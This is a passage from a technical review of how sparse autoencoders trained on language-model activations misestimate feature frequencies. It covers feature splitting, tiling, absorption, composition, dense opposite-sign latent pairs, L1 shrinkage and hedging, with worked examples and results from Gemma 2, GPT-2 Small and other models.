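Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. The shape of the manifold matters a great deal. On higher-dimensional hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre, the loss could keep falling up to at least 10,000 latents, and β was about 0.05 in six to eight dimensions. But when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, so that the feature could be weak or strong, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. Those latents probably point in the positive and negative directions along each axis. Features in language models seem to vary in strength, and the researchers consider this result probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling.

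Their estimate of α is less convincing. They sorted latents by firing frequency in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection for Gemma 2. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the exponent was −0.74 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about 32,000. They say this would imply an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature. But the exponent in their formula is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, which is impossible in their model. It is also circular to use latents' frequencies as features' frequencies when testing whether the two differ. They also note that tiling would distort the estimate. A second approach, which they call highly speculative, takes exponents from language model scaling laws and puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

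The researchers also looked for direct signs of tiling. If many latents tile one low-dimensional manifold, they should have nearly identical directions. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, few latents had such close neighbours. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined, every such neighbour was dead. SAEs trained on the image model Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, but these may be duplicates.

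*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) provides newer evidence that tiling does occur in a language model. It examined SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and found manifolds spread over many latents, each responding to a small region. Only the group as a whole preserved the manifold's shape. The frequency of a single latent in such a group measures how often the language model's variable falls within one region, which can be much lower than how often the variable is active. This supports the tiling half of the model. Runaway tiling would also require the number of latents per manifold to keep growing with the dictionary.

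### Whether splitting ends

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of features, and that smaller dictionaries return a coarser summary of that set. If so, measured frequencies would level off once the dictionary was large enough. Later work on the training loss gives reasons to doubt this.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, constructed a dataset for which the sensible dictionary is obvious. Each point is equally likely to come from either of two clouds in 100 dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. A point is its cloud's centre plus standard normal noise in each dimension, and the clouds are more than 95% separable. The ideal SAE would have two latents, one pointing towards each centre, each with a frequency of up to about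 50%.

Makelov and colleagues calculated the best loss such a pair could achieve at each L1 coefficient. They compared it with the loss of an SAE with 1,000 latent directions drawn at random from a scaled copy of the data distribution and the same threshold for every latent. The random SAE had the lower total loss across the range of coefficients, until the ideal pair fired on fewer than 2% of the points. They did not fit the random SAE's directions to a training sample, so overfitting can't explain the result, and more data would not reverse it. When they trained SAEs with many latents on these data, those SAEs also used many of their latents.

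Two latents do so badly because a point's squared length averages 104, and 100 of that comes from noise. Latents along the line between the centres can reconstruct only the part of a point on that line, which averages 5 of the 104. Latents in other directions can reduce some of the remaining error, which lowers the loss even though they describe only noise. The example is extreme in this respect, because in a language model some of what two latents leave out would be structure worth describing.

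The researchers built this example because they had seen something similar in GPT-2 Small. They trained SAEs on sentences that mention two people, repeat one of the names and have the other as the correct next word. In one attention head, the activations encode a binary variable, which name came first. The SAEs consistently split this variable into ten or more latents, which fired on small, mostly separate groups of sentences with no clear common meaning. If one value of the variable held for half the sentences, a single latent for it would fire on 50% of them all, but ten latents that never fired together would average 5% each. SAEs with different random seeds or training data found similar latents more often than chance would predict, so randomness in training doesn't fully explain the splitting.

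This looks less like a discovery than the base64 case does, where the narrow latents had different effects on the model's predictions. Makelov and colleagues don't call it a failure, because the binary variable may not be part of the best sparse description of the activations. Shi and colleagues take such examples as a reason to test causally whether split latents have distinct roles in the model. Without that test, we can't tell whether a frequency of 5% belongs to a real subdivision or an arbitrary one.

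In Dorrell's theory, the best dictionary activates at most one latent per token if enough latents are available. When an SAE reconstructs an activation vector from two latents with different directions, the L1 penalty counts the sum of their values, which is larger than the length of the reconstructed vector. A single latent pointing in the direction of the reconstruction would therefore give the same accuracy at a lower penalty.

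An SAE doesn't always need a separate latent for every data point to reach the lowest possible loss. Dorrell shows that points on the same ray (a half-line from the SAE's constant term b) can share one latent, which takes different values for different points. Points within a distance λ of b need no latent, where λ is half the coefficient on the L1 penalty. The smallest dictionary that reaches the lowest possible loss has one latent for each ray needed to cover the points farther away. On two-dimensional, cross-shaped data, an optimal dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm.

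The penalty also supplies a stopping condition. At an optimum for the current width, no further latent can help if

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ λ for every data point x

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The reasoning is short. A new latent that points along the remaining error of some data point reduces the squared error at a rate of twice the error's length, and adds to the penalty at a rate of 2λ. It lowers the loss only if the error is longer than λ. A stronger penalty therefore ends growth sooner, even when the data stay the same.

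GPT-2 Small seems to be some way from that point. Dorrell examined an SAE with 24,576 latents and a typical λ of about 2.3 in these units. Its errors had a standard deviation of about 3 in the direction in which they varied most alone. Some errors must therefore be longer than λ, so a wider dictionary could lower the loss further.

In the theory's limit, if a corpus has N tokens, no two activation vectors lie on the same ray, and none is within λ of b, each latent fires on exactly one token. Its measured frequency is then 1/N, so doubling the corpus halves it. Gao and colleagues described a similar extreme for an infinitely wide TopK SAE, but Dorrell's argument uses an L1 penalty and does not limit the number of active latents in advance.

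Real SAEs may stop splitting much earlier than Dorrell's idealised SAE, which can assign any value to any latent on any token, because a real encoder has to compute the values from a weighted sum and a threshold. This probably explains why Michaud and colleagues saw tiling stop when a feature's strength varied. If a threshold confines a latent to a narrow arc at one strength, the latent fires on a wider arc when the feature is stronger and doesn't fire when it is weaker. The idealised SAE would avoid this problem because Dorrell's rays don't depend on strength. How far splitting can go therefore depends on the encoder as well as on the penalty and the data.

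An experiment on small networks gave a more hopeful result. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. The paper trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three simple parity tasks, and then SAEs with half to sixteen times as many latents as neurons. It measured the effective number of features as exp(H), where H is the entropy of the latents' shares of total activation. At L1 coefficients of 0.1 and above, this number leveled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept growing over the whole range, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely.

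The paper interprets the plateau as the network's own structure and the growth at 0.01 as spurious splitting. But under Dorrell's condition, a stronger penalty alone would also produce a plateau. In a parity task, the researcher knows roughly how many features to expect and so can recognise a reasonable coefficient, which isn't possible in a language model. Splitting also raises the effective number. If a latent with 1% of the total activation splits into four equal, exclusive latents, the number rises by about 1.4%, and if every latent splits that way, it quadruples. The paper recommends comparing networks under identical SAE settings rather than relying on absolute counts, which change with the settings.

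### What a "rarest feature" figure can mean

If the rarest feature found in a language model is active on one token in ten million, that frequency is a poor estimate for the rarest thing the model represents. An SAE with 34 million latents has no dedicated latent for some boroughs that Sonnet can name, and a dictionary with ten times as many live latents would probably have latents for concepts about ten times rarer.

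The figure makes more sense as the dictionary's detection limit. If the Sonnet relation holds elsewhere, a dictionary with M live latents will have dedicated latents for most concepts much more common than one in M, and will lack them for most concepts much rarer than that. The figure is useful only alongside the number of live latents and the size of the sample used to count them.

If a rare latent matches a whole variable that the model uses, then the model's rarest feature is at least as rare as that latent. The dictionary doesn't limit how much rarer other features might be. This conclusion doesn't follow if the latent is only part of a more common feature, such as one arc of a circle or an arbitrary tenth of a binary variable. Changing the latent's value and watching the output wouldn't show whether it is a whole variable, because part of a common feature can also affect what the model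 writes.

A researcher can check for fragments by finding latents with similar directions and measuring the share of tokens on which at least one fires. If that share is much larger than the single latent's frequency, and the latents have no distinct effects on the model, the group's frequency is the better estimate. Comparing dictionaries of different widths also helps. The earthquake latents are better candidates for rare features than the eleven San Francisco latents because they had no counterpart in the smallest Sonnet SAE. Leask and colleagues make this comparison systematically with a method called stitching, which moves latents from one dictionary into another to see whether they add information or replace what was already there.

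## How absorption, composition and sign splitting change a latent's frequency

A latent can seem to match one of the model's features closely and still fire more or less often than that feature is active. In absorption, a general latent doesn't fire on tokens that a more specific latent covers. In composition, one latent represents a conjunction of features, such as "blue square". In sign splitting, one latent fires when a variable is high and another fires when it is low. These distortions arise within a single dictionary, so they would matter even if everyone agreed on the right width.

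### Absorption with two features

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use two features to prove that a sparsity penalty can favour absorption. The child feature occurs only when the parent feature does, just as the token "short" always starts with S. The parent's direction p and the child's direction c are orthogonal unit vectors. Each feature has the value 1 when active, so the activation vector is 0, p or p + c.

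The SAE has one latent for each feature. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction the child's latent has absorbed:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | p − δc | p |
| Child latent | c | c + δp |

When only the parent feature is active, the parent latent has the value 1 and the child latent has the value 0, so the reconstruction is p. When both features are active, the parent latent has the value 1 − δ and the child latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is then

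(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

which is exact for every δ. The reconstruction error therefore reveals nothing about how much absorption has taken place.

The L1 penalty does depend on δ. If the parent occurs alone on a share a of tokens and with the child on a share b, the latents' values add up to an average of

a + b(2 − δ)

per token, which falls steadily as δ rises. Suppose that a is 3% and b is 1%, so the parent feature is active on 4% of tokens and the child on 1%. Without absorption, the two latents have exactly these frequencies, which sum to 0.05. At δ = 1, the parent latent no longer fires when the child is present. Its frequency is 3% instead of 4%, and the sum has dropped to 0.04.

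The frequency changes much more abruptly than the penalty. At δ = 0.9, the average penalty has fallen to 0.041, but the parent latent still has a value of 0.1 when both features are active, so its frequency remains 4%. A JumpReLU threshold just above 0.1 would cut the frequency to 3%.

In this proof, the child's decoder direction gets longer as δ rises, which many SAEs don't allow. The conclusion still holds if we fix its length at one. The child latent must then have a value of √(1 + δ²) when both features are active, and the average penalty still falls, from 0.05 to about 0.044. The child latent keeps the right frequency as δ rises, but its direction moves away from c. At δ = 1 it points halfway between p and c, so the dictionary's two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, while the model's two directions are at right angles.

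Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with four features, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them all. They then made one of the rarer features occur only alongside the common one, and the common feature's latent stopped firing when both were present. The latent would therefore fire on 20% of inputs, although the feature was still active on 25%.

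Absorption can be incomplete when features vary in strength. In another run, the parent feature's value varied around 1. When the child was also active, the parent's latent had a value of 0.22 if the parent feature was at 1.0, 0.12 at 0.9, and zero at 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The latent's measured frequency then depends on how often the parent feature is weak. In a further run, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent fell to 0.67 when both features were active, but it still fired, so its measured frequency was still correct.

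Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also saw it in a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2, trained on data with twelve features. But given the frequencies they chose, an average of 2.14 features were active at once, and complete absorption would lower the average number of latents needed from 2.14 to 1.90. The SAE therefore had too few active latents to represent every feature separately, and we can't tell from this experiment whether absorption would have occurred with a larger k.

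### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

To measure absorption in a language model, researchers need a property that the model demonstrably uses and that they can check for every token. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name first letters, and for each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activation vector at the word's token whether the word starts with that letter. They compared the probes with latents from the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

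In an SAE at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, one latent looks like a detector for words that start with S. It fires on most of them, but not on "short", where a latent that responds to variants of that word fires instead. This second latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its value on "short" is about five times the main latent's typical value, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent usually does.

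Zeroing the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model represents "starts with S" on the word "short", and that the main latent fails to activate there because of the dictionary.

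To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues first found the latent or small group of latents that best identified each letter. They then took the words that the probe classified correctly but that none of those latents fired on. A word counted as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that latent's direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

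The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and both L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. But not every missed word is due to absorption. At low L0, letter latents rarely fired on words with the wrong first letter but missed many with the right one. At high L0, they missed few words with the right letter but fired on many with the wrong one. By the relation F = c · r / q, the latent's frequency is therefore too low at low L0 and too high at high L0.

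The measured absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words on which several latents jointly absorb the letter or the main latent still fires weakly. The measurement also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because around layer 18 the model copies the letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer. After that, changing latents at the word has little effect.

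We can't calculate the error in a firing frequency from an absorption rate, even an accurate one, because the rate is a share of the words in a test set, whereas a firing frequency counts each word as often as it occurs in text. Results for Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that common words are more likely than rare ones to have their own latents. Absorption could then affect a small share of the words that start with a letter but a large share of their occurrences. If specific latents fire in place of the general latent on a share s of a feature's occurrences, the general latent's frequency is 1 − s times the feature's.

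A latent can also keep its apparent meaning while its frequency falls as the dictionary grows. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of several widths on a small model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she" and "girl", and on names including "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. Someone who examined only the most typical examples would probably describe both general latents as "female words" and might conclude that the feature was rarer than it had seemed.

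### Composition

Absorption requires one feature to depend on another, but a sparsity penalty can also distort the frequencies of independent features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose every input has one colour and one shape, and all nine combinations are equally common.

An SAE with six latents can have one for each of three colours and one for each of three shapes. Each latent fires on a third of inputs, and L0 is 2. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square". Each latent fires on a ninth of inputs, and L0 is 1. Both dictionaries can reconstruct every input perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations.

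The effect on frequency grows quickly with the number of attributes. If a model represents ten independent attributes, each with three equally common values, a dictionary with one latent per value has 30 latents that each fire on a third of inputs. A dictionary with one latent per combination of values has 59,049 latents that each fire on about 0.0017% of inputs. Judging by a histogram of those frequencies, the model would seem to have tens of thousands of very rare features instead of 30 common ones.

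An SAE doesn't have to replace all the separate latents for their frequencies to change. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, consider two features, A and B, that are each simply present or absent. With two latents, the frequencies are correct and L0 is the sum of the two. If the SAE adds a third latent for cases where both are present, the first two need to fire only when their feature occurs alone. With P(A) for the frequency of A, A's latent then has the frequency

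P(A) − P(A and B)

and L0 falls by P(A and B), while the reconstruction stays the same.

The size of this effect depends on how strongly A and B are correlated. If each is present on 10% of tokens and they are independent, they occur together on 1%, and A's latent has a frequency of 9%. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, A's latent has a frequency of only 2%. Absorption is the special case in which B never occurs without A, so the latent for B alone never fires.

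Adding the third latent always reduces L0, but Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest comparing dictionaries by the number of bits needed to transmit which latents are active. In the independent case, two latents need about 0.94 bits per token and three need 0.95, so the third latent isn't worth adding. In the correlated case, three latents need only 0.69 bits. Under this criterion, A's latent would keep its correct frequency of 10% when the features are independent, but would have a frequency of 2% when they are strongly correlated.

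Some latents in real SAEs look like compositions. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths on GPT-2 Small and found latents in the wider SAE whose directions were similar to those of several latents in the narrower one. But similar directions alone don't show that the language model stores the components as separate variables. If the model has a single variable for "blue square", the composed latent's frequency is the correct one.

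### Dense latents and opposite pairs

Latents at the other end of the histogram fire on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* defines a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and tests whether dense latents are an artefact of training. The researchers took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed a subspace spanned by the same number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before.

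The high frequencies therefore seem to come from something in the model's activations. This makes the frequency penalty that Smith and colleagues tried seem less attractive, because it may hide a dense signal instead of correcting a training error. But the experiment shows only that the signal lies somewhere in the subspace, not that each dense latent has the same frequency as one of the model's variables.

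Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. The study scored each latent against its most nearly opposite partner by multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by that of their decoder directions. Perfect opposites score 1, because both similarities are −1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The study found the same trend for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and for GPT-2 Small as well as Gemma 2 2B.

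The likely reason is that latents can't take negative values. If a variable is positive on half of all tokens and negative on the other half, an SAE needs one latent for each sign. Each latent has a frequency of about 50%, although the variable is active on every token. Dorrell notes that these pairs disappear in AbsoluteTopK SAEs, which allow latents to be negative.

Dorrell also worked out when an SAE with an L1 penalty should use such a pair for a single variable that has a lowest value, such as zero. If the penalty is very small, the SAE should use one latent when the variable is above its lowest value less than half the time, and two latents with opposite directions when it is above it more than half the time. Extra latents don't help, and when Dorrell optimised ten latents to encode one dense variable, only two were active.

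The threshold is one half because the SAE learns its own zero point, the constant term b. In one dimension with a very small penalty, the best value for b is the variable's median. One latent then covers values above the median and the other covers values below it. If the variable is at its lowest value more than half the time, that value is the median, so nothing lies below it and the second latent isn't needed.

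This gives misleading frequencies for dense features that are never negative. Suppose a feature is positive on 60% of tokens and zero on the other 40%. Its median is above zero, so one latent fires on the half of tokens with higher values, and the other fires on the half with lower values, including all the tokens where the feature is absent. Each latent has a frequency of about 50%, rather than the feature's true 60%, and one or the other fires on nearly every token. An SAE trained on a language model has to fit b to all its features at once, so the dividing line may not be exactly at the median, but the same kind of error can occur wherever b differs from the feature's own zero.

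Dorrell argues that this explains why dense latents don't fire on more than half of tokens. The pairs in the Gemma study fit this explanation, although the study also cites earlier reports of latents that did.

For some dense variables, it isn't clear what the true frequency would be. The study found latents that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. Every token has such a distance, so there is no natural state in which the variable is inactive. Other dense latents, in the middle layers, seem to track whatever topic is current, so their frequency can't be the frequency of any one concept. For example, one pair of latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

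The final layers also have dense latents that raise or lower the probability of next tokens with a particular first letter. In the layer 25 SAE, the latent for R fires on 16% of tokens, while a narrower latent for words that start with "br" fires on 0.6%. The 21 dense first-letter latents are a fifth of the dense latents at that layer, so there are about 105 in total. Each dense latent fires on more than 10% of tokens, so all of the dense latents together account for more than ten active latents on an average token. That can be a substantial part of L0, even though dense latents are a tiny share of the dictionary.

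### A latent never fires only while another does

Dorrell's result about "dog" and "labrador" latents is a special case of a more general condition, which accounts for absorption as well as splitting. The condition compares the directions of two latents with how they fire. Call the latents "parent" and "child", and let θ be the angle between their decoder directions. On the tokens where the parent is off, let m be the child's highest value. Let z̄ be the child's average value over all tokens. For any pair that is sometimes off at the same time, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

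1 − cos θ ≤ m / z̄

If the child never fires while the parent is off, m is zero. The inequality then holds only if cos θ is 1, meaning the two latents have the same direction.

In the two-feature example, a small amount of absorption subtracts some of the child's value from the parent latent and adds some of the parent's direction to the child latent. If the child never occurs alone, this reduces the penalty without adding reconstruction error. If the child does occur alone, its latent adds some of the parent's direction when the parent is absent, and the parent latent can't go below zero to cancel it.

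Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using about 65,000 tokens of web text similar to the SAE's training data. Roughly 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% increased the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again with no violations.

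Violations did appear when Dorrell used the same SAE on activations it wasn't trained for. There were 22 violating pairs at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4, but none at layers 7 and 9. The SAE also failed on French and German text and on code. One latent that normally responds to foreign words in English text fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active every time a latent for words like "as" fired. This was not the case on English web text. Whether one latent fires only when another does therefore depends on the text, and a nested pair found on new text may not reflect a nested relationship in the model.

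The clean result on ordinary web text is mainly evidence about SAEs, because training discourages nested latents whether or not GPT-2 Small has nested variables. It also doesn't show how wrong the frequencies are. If the child is rare, its average value is small, so a single token on which it fires without the parent can satisfy the inequality. The parent latent might be off on nearly all of the child's tokens or on only one. A few stray firings of the child latent on unrelated text would also satisfy the inequality, even if the parent latent had the right frequency.

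### When adding latents together gives the right frequency

In the two-feature example, adding the two latents' frequencies fully corrects the error. The parent latent fires on 3% of tokens and the child latent on a different 1%, for a total of 4%. Adding also works for composition. The latents for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles each fire on a ninth of inputs, so together they fire on a third, the frequency of blue. Adding works for an opposite pair too, if the variable really takes both signs and b is at the variable's zero.

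Partial absorption can make the sum of the parent and child latents' frequencies too high. At δ = 0.9, the parent fires on 4% of tokens and the child on 1%, but the parent also fires on all of the child's tokens, so the sum of 5% counts those tokens twice. Counting the tokens on which at least one of the two fires, as with the fragments of a split feature, gives 4% at every value of δ.

The harder problem is knowing which latents to include. Chanin and colleagues found two latents in one SAE for words that start with L, one for capitals and one for lower case, and anyone who looked at their typical examples would see that they belong together. But the "short" latent looks like a latent for one word, and its direction is only weakly aligned with the probe for S. In most cases of absorption they detected, the absorbing latent's alignment with the probe was between 0.05 and 0.15. They could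 find these latents only because they had trained a probe, which requires someone to name the concept and label examples of it.

With a probe direction u, a researcher could also measure a feature's frequency without choosing latents. Each active latent i contributes its value fᵢ multiplied by the overlap between its decoder direction and u. The sum of these contributions estimates how much of the feature is in the reconstruction, and the feature's frequency is the share of tokens on which the sum exceeds some cutoff. This method would count "short" as a word that starts with S. But small overlaps with many unrelated latents would add noise, and the result would depend on the cutoff. The method would also require choosing the concept in advance, so it would miss features that nobody has thought to name.

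Correcting individual frequencies doesn't correct L0, because one latent can belong to several features. The "blue square" latent counts towards both blue and square. In that example, the corrected frequencies of the six features add up to 2, while the dictionary's L0 is 1. L0 can therefore be well below the average number of features active in the model, and measuring the gap requires a full list of what each latent combines.

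Adding the latents' frequencies doesn't recover the frequency of the dense feature that was positive on 60% of tokens, because its two latents together fire on nearly all tokens. A researcher would need to know which value counts as zero for the language model, and the SAE doesn't provide it. According to the Gemma study, dense features are also active together so often that an SAE can reconstruct them equally well from mixtures of their directions. The latents would then span the right subspace without matching any of the variables in it, and no combination of their firing frequencies would give the frequency of any one variable. The study explains fewer than half of the dense latents it examined, and suggests that some of them may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

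## How the sparsity setting changes what the latents stand for

Doubling k in a TopK SAE doubles the mean firing frequency, but the sparsity setting also affects which directions the SAE learns. Frequencies measured at different settings can therefore differ by more than scale. A latent at k = 32 and its closest counterpart at k = 64 may respond to different things, in which case their frequencies measure different quantities.

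### What an L1 penalty does to one latent

Take a latent that already points exactly along one feature. On a token where the feature has the value a, giving the latent the value f costs

(a − f)² + λf

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. The cost is lowest at f = a − λ/2 if a is greater than λ/2, and at f = 0 otherwise. The penalty therefore shrinks every firing by λ/2 and silences all firings weaker than that. A ReLU encoder can achieve this exactly, with an offset of −λ/2.

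Suppose the feature is active on 10% of tokens, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2 the latent fires on 9% of tokens, and with λ = 1 it fires on 5%, although its direction is correct in both cases. If the feature instead always had the value 1 when active, the latent would fire on 10% of tokens until λ reached 2. So an L1 penalty can make a feature that is often weak look rarer than an equally common one that is always strong.

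Other designs also remove weak firings, but without shrinking the rest. In the same example, a JumpReLU latent with a penalty of λ per firing should fire only when a² is greater than λ, and it then keeps its full value. In a TopK SAE, whether a weak firing is kept depends on the other latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) points out that once k latents are active, a new one can fire only if another stops.

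An L1 coefficient means little without the scale of the activations, because if they are all multiplied by ten, the coefficient must also be multiplied by ten to have the same effect. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) trained SAEs on the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations. A coefficient of 0.1 gave an L0 of 2,957, but after the activations were rescaled, a coefficient of 0.08 gave an L0 of 42.9.

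Shrinkage is easy to detect in real SAEs. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used a measure that equals 1 when reconstructions are unbiased and is lower when they are systematically too small. For L1 SAEs, it was below 1 and fell further as the L1 coefficient rose. Their alternative, the Gated SAE, uses one calculation to decide which latents fire and another to set their values, and applies the penalty only to the first. Gated SAEs removed the shrinkage at typical settings and needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs to reconstruct activations comparably well.

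Gao and colleagues found that correcting the activation values in L1 SAEs closed only part of the gap in reconstruction between them and TopK SAEs. They kept the dictionary and the set of active latents fixed, then searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. The values tended to rise in L1 SAEs, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them, but showed no such bias in TopK SAEs. The rest of the gap must come from which latents fire or which directions they point in.

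### Training with too few active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied how L0 affects latents' directions, using artificial activations with known features. Their smallest example has five features at right angles to one another, each active on 40% of inputs. An average of two features are therefore active per input, and they call this number the true L0. The first feature is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated.

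A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features. When the researchers started another SAE at this solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from the solution. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature's direction, but none of one another's. When the researchers made the correlations negative, these four latents took on a negative amount of the first feature's direction instead. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents bore almost no resemblance to the features.

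A larger example had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The most common feature was active on about a third of inputs and the rarest on 5%. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures of features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and those for the most common features were particularly bad.

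A low L0 therefore does more harm than just making latents fire less often. Once a latent points along a mixture of features, its firing frequency is no longer the frequency of any one feature. If the latents kept their directions and only fired less, each frequency would be too low but would still correspond to an identifiable feature.

Setting L0 too low early in training can also leave latents wrong after L0 is corrected. When the researchers started training at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE still learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong. Two SAEs with the same width and final L0 can therefore have different dictionaries because their L0 differed earlier in training.

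### Why the wrong dictionary reconstructs better

To find out why training produces mixtures, the researchers built an SAE from the 50 true features and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88. The SAE trained at that L0 had incorrect latents but an error of only 2.73.

The correct dictionary reconstructs inputs poorly because it has to leave out about half of the active features, and the latents that do fire contain no part of the missing ones. A mixed latent can supply part of a correlated feature whose own latent didn't fire. It sometimes adds that part when the feature is absent, but on average mixing removes more error than it adds.

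This undermines a standard way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. In the 50-feature example, the trained SAEs had lower errors than the true dictionary whenever L0 was below 11, so anyone who judged by the plot would reject a training method that found the correct features. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the latents' frequencies match those of the true features.

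*Sparse but Wrong* illustrates the effect with two features, f₁ and f₂, and an SAE that can activate only one latent at a time. Each feature has the value 1 when active. f₁ occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. If the first latent points along f₁, the SAE misses f₂ whenever both are active, for an average error of 0.4. If the first latent points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, the average error is about 0.15.

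That calculation keeps the second latent fixed along f₂. If this latent could move too, the SAE could do better by using one latent for f₁ alone and one for f₁ + f₂, which would reconstruct every input perfectly with at most one active latent. This is the "blue square" kind of composition. Each latent would fire on 40% of inputs, even though f₁ is active on 80%.

The paper's more general theorem covers any number of orthogonal features. It assumes a TopK SAE with one latent per feature, the same directions in its encoder and decoder, and no bias terms. Suppose latent i sometimes fires on an input where feature j is also active but j's latent misses the top k. Tilting latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε lowers the squared error on those inputs roughly in proportion to ε, and raises it on all other inputs at most in proportion to ε². A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average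 error, so the true dictionary is not a local minimum and training will move away from it.

The condition holds whenever some inputs have more than k active features, which can happen even when k equals the true L0. In the 50-feature example, the number of active features averages 11 but varies, so some inputs have more than 11. The theorem therefore also rules out the true dictionary for a TopK SAE at k = 11. The SAEs in the experiments used BatchTopK, which can assign more than k latents to inputs with many active features, so it has to leave out very few features at the true L0. The theorem also doesn't determine how far the directions move, and the change could be negligible if two features rarely occur together.

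The theorem implies that a latent gains from taking on a positive amount of any feature that is sometimes left out while the latent fires, even if the two are independent. But the five-feature example showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. This is probably because the theorem leaves out the constant b that an SAE adds to every reconstruction. Experiments on SAEs with too few latents show the effect of b.

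### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

An SAE can also be too narrow to have a latent for every active feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls the resulting mixing of features in latents hedging. *Sparse but Wrong* treats mixing at low L0 as a version of the same problem, in which the feature has a latent, but that latent can't fire often enough.

The simplest case is an SAE with one latent and two features, each with the value 1 when active. Suppose the latent fires exactly when f₁ is active. Along the direction of f₂, the SAE can add a constant amount b₂ to every reconstruction and a further amount β whenever the latent fires. The squared error is lowest when the total matches the average of f₂ in each case:

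b₂ = P(f₂ | not f₁)

β = P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | not f₁)

If the features are independent, β is zero and the constant alone accounts for f₂. Chanin and colleagues found this when they trained such an SAE. With f₂ active on 20% of inputs, the latent learned only f₁, and b included f₂'s direction with a magnitude of 0.2. They also tried the three kinds of dependence in the table below, with f₁ active on 25% of inputs. The last two columns are calculated, and the last assumes that the latent fires whenever its encoder direction gives a positive value.

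| Relation between the features | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ without f₁) | β | Latent's firing frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 25% |
| f₂ occurs only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 32.5% |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 25% |

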